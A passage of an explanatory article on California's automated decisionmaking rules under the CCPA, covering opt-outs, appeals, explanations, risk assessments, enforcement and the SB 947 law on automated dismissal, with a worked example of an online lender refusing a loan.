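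Section 1798.125 of the Civil Code bans retaliation against people who opt out or request an explanation. An employer couldn't, for example, cut a worker's hours because she asked how its software had set her bonus.

### Example: an online lender refuses a loan

Suppose a self-employed caterer asks an online lender for $20,000 to buy a van. The lender's software scores her on her bank transactions and sales, and it rejects anyone who scores below 600, with no human review. This example assumes that none of the data exemptions apply, because the loan is for her business and the lender uses no credit report.

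Before she connects her bank account, the lender has to show her a notice. It might read:

> We use software to decide whether to approve your loan. It scores you from 300 to 900 based on your bank transactions, your sales and how long you have been in business. We reject every application that scores below 600, and no employee reviews the score. You can opt out through this link or by phone. If you do, a loan officer will decide using your tax returns and bank statements. You can also use our privacy form to ask how the software assessed you. The law prohibits us from retaliating against you for using your privacy rights.

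If she opts out at this point, the lender can't run the software on her information, but the loan officer can still turn her down. If she opts out after the refusal, the lender must stop using the software on her information and tell any outside scoring company to do the same, but she may have to apply again to get a human decision.

If the lender had instead chosen to offer appeals, its notice would explain how to appeal, and the applicant couldn't stop the software from scoring her. After the refusal, she might send a signed contract for a season of weddings, which her past transactions don't show. The reviewer would have to consider it along with the score and could approve the loan.

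Whichever route the lender chose, she can ask for an explanation. A good answer might be:

> We used the software to decide on your application for a $20,000 loan. It gave you a score of 540. Your uneven monthly income lowered the score most, followed by two overdrafts in January. We refused the loan solely because you scored below 600, and no employee took part in the decision. We do not plan to use this score for any other significant decision.

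The lender would add the statement on retaliation and instructions for exercising her other rights. If its records showed the overdrafts by mistake, she could ask for a correction, though Article 11 doesn't require the lender to score her again. The lender might try to withhold the cutoff of 600 as a trade secret, but it would still have to explain that a low score caused the refusal.

These would be the deadlines if the lender received her request on Monday, 1 March 2027:

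| Request | Must the lender verify her identity? | Confirm receipt by | Act or respond by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out after scoring | No, and it can't require verification | No set date | 22 March |
| Appeal | Yes | 15 March | 15 April, or 30 May if extended |
| Explanation | Yes | 15 March | 15 April, or 30 May if extended |

### How many people can refuse?

Article 11 doesn't guarantee anyone an opt-out, because a business can offer a human appeal instead for any kind of significant decision. Borrowers, tenants, patients, and workers facing demotion or dismissal get whichever of the two the business chooses. In hiring, admissions, work assignments and pay, a business whose tool meets the conditions doesn't have to offer either.

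One commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to keep the opt-out even where a business offers appeals. The Agency declined, saying that the rules balance privacy against flexibility for businesses and that it would monitor the market. A business commenter wanted consumers to have only a right to appeal an adverse decision, with any opt-out made as part of the appeal. The Agency objected that the CCPA directs it to write rules on opt-out rights and that it can't amend the statute. That objection is in some tension with the human appeal exception, which lets each business choose to offer an appeal instead of the opt-out.

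For someone who just wants the loan, an appeal may be more useful than an opt-out. It comes after the refusal, when the person knows there is something to contest, and the reviewer has to look at their evidence. But an appeal doesn't keep the person's information out of the software, and the reviewer sees the score, which may influence their judgment. An appeal can also take 45 or even 90 days, and an apartment or a job will often have gone to someone else well before then.

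Reviewers may not consider appeals carefully. Gedye and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation that found doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in a system for rejecting claims. Those doctors were signing off on rejections rather than hearing appeals, so the example shows only how perfunctory a required review can become. Some employers told the Agency that offering an appeal would be as burdensome as letting people opt out. If they are right, some businesses may prefer to offer the opt-out.

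The objection is strongest for job applicants and workers. One commenter complained that an employer could "simply pronounce" that its tool met the conditions for the work allocation exception. The Agency answered that employers must actually comply. That is legally correct but, as with human involvement, leaves open who would find out if they didn't. In this case, though, the worker at least receives a notice that names the exception, and so knows what to challenge.

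Proving that the exception doesn't apply would be harder. Journalists found that the hiring tool Retorio changed its assessment of an applicant who put on glasses or a headscarf, or added a bookshelf to the background. Another tool, Curious Thing, gave high scores for English to someone who answered entirely in German. An employer could hardly argue that a tool with such faults "works" for choosing staff, and would probably lose the exception. But a rejected applicant sees at most an explanation of their own result. A business may add statistics on how other people scored, but the regulations don't require it.

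The word "solely" in the exceptions may preserve more opt-outs than the critics expected. An employer that uses software both to assign shifts and to pick people for demotion doesn't appear to qualify for the work allocation exception, because it isn't using the software solely to allocate work or set pay. Its staff could then opt out of both uses, unless the employer offered appeals. Businesses asked the Agency several times to delete "solely", but the Agency kept it so that the exceptions would not become too broad.

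## Compliance dates, risk assessments and enforcement

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with Article 11. Some other duties already apply, including the duty to assess the risks of a new ADMT system before using it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The regulations take effect, and new uses of ADMT for significant decisions need a risk assessment first |
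| 1 January 2027 | Article 11 duties begin (Colorado's law starts the same day) |
| 1 July 2027 | SB 947, a separate California law on automated discipline and dismissal, begins to apply |
| 31 December 2027 | Deadline for assessing risky processing that began before 2026 and is still going on |
| 1 April 2028 | First filings due on risk assessments carried out in 2026 and 2027 |

Businesses that need cybersecurity audits must file their first certifications by 1 April 2028 if their annual revenue is over $100 million, by 1 April 2029 if it is $50 million to $100 million, and by 1 April 2030 if it is under $50 million.

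### Existing systems and new ones

Section 7200(b) of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations sets the start date for Article 11. A business that already uses ADMT for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. After that, a business must comply whenever it uses ADMT for a significant decision. Older systems are not exempt, and a company that first installs a system in June 2027 must comply as soon as it uses it for a significant decision.

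Suppose three employers use the same software to reject job applicants without human involvement. The first has used it since 2024, so it must give notices from 1 January 2027 but has until the end of that year to finish its risk assessment. It could therefore give notices for most of 2027 before assessing the software's risks. The second started using the software in March 2026 and should have completed its assessment before then. The third plans to start in March 2027 and must complete the assessment and have the notice in place before it begins.

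Article 11 has no special rule for applications pending at the deadline. If someone applies in December 2026 and an employer uses software to reject her in January, the employer is using ADMT after the deadline, but it collected her information before it owed her a notice. The safest course is probably to send the notice before running the software.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026, *A view from DC*) estimated that January's inflation adjustment would raise the CCPA's revenue threshold to about $28 million, though the official figure had not appeared by 20 November. A company just above the current threshold could therefore stop being covered in the month the rules begin to apply, unless it meets one of the other tests for coverage.

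### What a risk assessment involves

A business must assess the risks before it uses ADMT for a significant decision. It must also assess them before it processes personal information to train ADMT for such decisions, or to train technology that recognizes faces or emotions, verifies identity, or profiles people by their physical traits. A developer must do the assessment even if it only plans to let other companies use the trained system.

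This duty applies more broadly than Article 11. For example, an employer must assess the risks of software that infers workers' reliability or performance from systematic observation, even if the employer never uses the results to make decisions about them. Selling personal information and most processing of sensitive information, such as health data, also require an assessment. A hiring tool with a genuine human reviewer may therefore need one even though it isn't ADMT.

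The assessment has these steps:

1. State the specific purpose of the processing. "For security purposes" is too generic.
2. List the categories of personal information involved, including the minimum needed for that purpose.
3. Describe how the business will collect, use, share and keep the information, roughly how many people it concerns, and what the business tells them. For ADMT that makes significant decisions, the description must cover the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, as well as its output and how the business will use it.
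4. Identify the benefits to the business, the people concerned and the public.
5. Identify the harms to people's privacy and what causes them. The regulations' examples include unlawful discrimination, lower pay based on profiling, and emotional distress.
6. Set out any planned safeguards. These may include policies and training to make sure that ADMT works and does not unlawfully discriminate, but the regulations don't require them.
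7. Record whether the business will go ahead, who supplied the information, and who approved the assessment and when. At least one approver must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead.

Employees whose jobs involve the processing must take part in the risk assessment. The business may also consult outside experts or the people affected. A company that supplies another business with ADMT trained on personal information must share any facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. Without this rule, an employer that bought a hiring tool might be unable to describe the tool's logic.

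Under section 7154, risk assessments are meant to lead businesses to limit or stop their use of personal information when the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. The section only states this as a goal, and nothing else in the article on risk assessments expressly forbids a business from going ahead with the processing. The business also weighs the risks and benefits itself, and it may count benefits to itself.

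The written report may not contain that weighing. The regulations require the business to "identify and document" the information for most steps in its report, but only to "identify" the benefits and harms. A business could argue that its report needs to cover the safeguards but not the harms they address.

A business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose that creates new risks. It must keep the assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

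### What the Agency receives

Businesses don't routinely send the Agency their assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's announcement of the final rules refers to "a summary of their risk assessment information", but the required filing contains little about the risks themselves. It gives:

- the business's name, a contact person and the period covered
- the number of assessments, in total and for each type of processing
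- the categories of personal information involved
- a statement by a senior executive, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments and that the filing is accurate.

The Agency and the state's Attorney General receive the reports themselves only on request. Either can ask at any time, and the business then has 30 days to hand them over.

The filings should still help with enforcement, because they will show which businesses say they use ADMT for significant decisions. The Agency could compare that list with the companies it would expect to see on it. But a company that wrongly believes its tools fall outside the definition of ADMT because it has human reviewers will report none, so the labor coalition's concern about undetected violations remains. The first filings will also arrive 15 months after Article 11 begins.

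### Who can enforce the rules

The Agency can investigate and fine a business, and the Attorney General can take it to court. People can't sue a business for breaking Article 11, because section 1798.150 of the Civil Code allows private lawsuits under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. A rejected applicant could still sue under another law, such as one against discrimination, if she had evidence that the employer broke it.

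Fines can reach $7,988 per violation, according to the employment law firm Littler, but the CCPA reserves that rate for intentional violations and those involving children under 16. The maximum for other violations was originally $2,500, which would be about $2,663 with the same 6.5% inflation adjustment that the Agency made to the revenue threshold. Both amounts are due for another adjustment in January 2027. If the Agency counted each person as a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could face a fine of about $2.7 million, or $8 million if the failure was intentional.

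Anyone can file a sworn complaint with the Agency. The complaint must state the facts, include any supporting evidence and allow the Agency to discuss it with the business. The Agency must then tell the person in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why. The Agency can also act on anonymous tips or open an investigation on its own.

Before a case goes to an administrative hearing, the Agency decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the business broke the law. The business can't appeal that finding, but it can settle at any point before the hearing ends, subject to the board's approval. When deciding which violations to pursue, the Agency may consider how recently a requirement took effect and whether the business tried in good faith to comply. A business that makes mistakes in early 2027 can therefore ask for leniency, but it has no right to a grace period.

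### The gig-economy audit and the Hertz settlement

The Agency can also audit businesses, with or without warning, and can seek a subpoena or warrant if they don't cooperate. It created an Audits Division in February 2026 and modeled its first industry-wide audit on the Federal Trade Commission's market studies, according to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026).

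That audit began in July and covers ride-hailing, delivery and task platforms in California. It tests whether they comply with the CCPA's existing right to know what information a company holds about a person, including whether they answer requests completely and within 45 days. Although the audit does not enforce Article 11, Chief Privacy Auditor Sabrina Ross linked it to automated decisions in CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Launches First Sectoral Audit, Targets Gig Economy Platforms* (2026): "You cannot contest a decision made by an algorithm without the underlying data."

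Audits may be the best answer to the concern about undetected violations, because the Agency can start one without waiting for a complaint from someone who never received a notice. In August, *Audits Update* (Ross, 2026) listed ADMT audits among the division's plans for 2027. Their effect will depend on how many companies the newly formed division can examine.

The Hertz case shows the usual route to a fine. The Agency's Enforcement Division alleged that the car rental company had ignored browser signals opting people out of the sale and sharing of their data, and had made opting out unnecessarily difficult. Hertz settled, and the Agency announced the board's decision on 17 November 2026. The company must pay $1.55 million and test every quarter that its opt-outs work. This case didn't involve Article 11 either, because those duties had not yet begun.

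A second settlement announced that day may be a better guide to how the Agency could enforce the ADMT rules. The board ordered the clothing company Filson to stop certain sales and sharing of personal information until it certified that it was complying with detailed requirements, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Filson's fine was only $217,987, because it had shown that it couldn't afford a multi-million-dollar one. If a similar order made a lender or large employer suspend its ADMT until it complied, the suspension could cost the company far more than the fine.

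### Possible changes to the rules

Article 11 has not changed since OAL approved it, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no lawsuit challenging it. Opponents have already made arguments they could use in one. CalChamber claimed that the Agency exceeded its authority, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued during the rulemaking that the draft rules placed an "undue and impermissible burden on interstate commerce".

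The Agency's newest proposal, published on 4 December, concerns browser opt-out signals of the kind at issue in the Hertz case. CalPrivacy (2026) describes no change to Article 11 in it. In a November staff recommendation, *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, Anderson and McCulloh proposed that businesses confirm certain privacy requests within 10 calendar days of receiving them instead of 10 business days. This would affect ADMT requests slightly, because the same section of the regulations governs requests for explanations and appeals. The online lender in the earlier example would probably have to confirm the caterer's request by 11 March instead of 15 March.

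In their presentation, they also recommended a tool to help people write privacy requests and a template web form for businesses to receive them. These could make Article 11 easier to use if they cover ADMT, but they would not settle how much analysis counts as human involvement. The Agency's main guidance on that question still seems to be its Final Statement of Reasons.

The SECURE Data Act, a Republican privacy bill in Congress, would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CalPrivacy warned in April that the bill would cancel many existing CCPA rights (*California Privacy Protection Agency Releases Letter Opposing the SECURE Data Act*, 2026), and in June it joined a coalition of attorneys general and state agencies against the bill (*The California Privacy Protection Agency Opposes Federal Legislation*, 2026).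 If Congress overrode the CCPA, Article 11 would probably lose its force too. But the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Zweifel-Keegan still expected California's rules to begin on schedule.

### SB 947 and automated dismissal

Article 11 allows a company to let software alone decide to fire someone, as long as the company gives notice, offers an opt-out or an appeal, and explains the decision on request. From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will forbid employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

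Governor Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it and CalChamber led the opposition, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), also requires employers that rely "primarily" on a system's output to have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. An employer that goes ahead must give the employee a separate written notice with the decision, stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that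 the system used.

SB 947 covers systems that merely "assist" human decisions, so a manager's careful review doesn't exempt the software from the law, though it does under Article 11. SB 947 also applies to employers too small for the CCPA and to most public employers. But it covers only systems derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. A simple rule for dismissing anyone who is late three times could be ADMT but might fall outside SB 947.

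The law doesn't define "primarily". CalChamber complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", which is a reasonable criticism here. If a manager reads a file for ten minutes after software recommends dismissal, it is hard to say whether the employer relied primarily on the manager or the software. Unlike Article 11, the law helps employees by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

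The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, but the penalty is only $500 per violation. Legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped most references to "deactivation", the term gig platforms use for cutting off a worker's account. As a result, SB 947 probably doesn't protect drivers and couriers who are independent contractors. It also doesn't protect unionized employees if their collective agreement explicitly waives the law and meets certain other conditions.

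Businesses covered by the CCPA must still follow the Agency's ADMT rules, even if they give the notices that SB 947 requires. Suppose a warehouse company's software recommends dismissing a slow worker, and a supervisor checks the recommendation against the worker's output records. That check may be enough to corroborate the recommendation under SB 947. But if the supervisor doesn't understand how the software scores people, or has no authority to reject its recommendation, the check doesn't count as human involvement under Article 11. The company would then owe the worker a notice before it used the software and another when it dismissed them.
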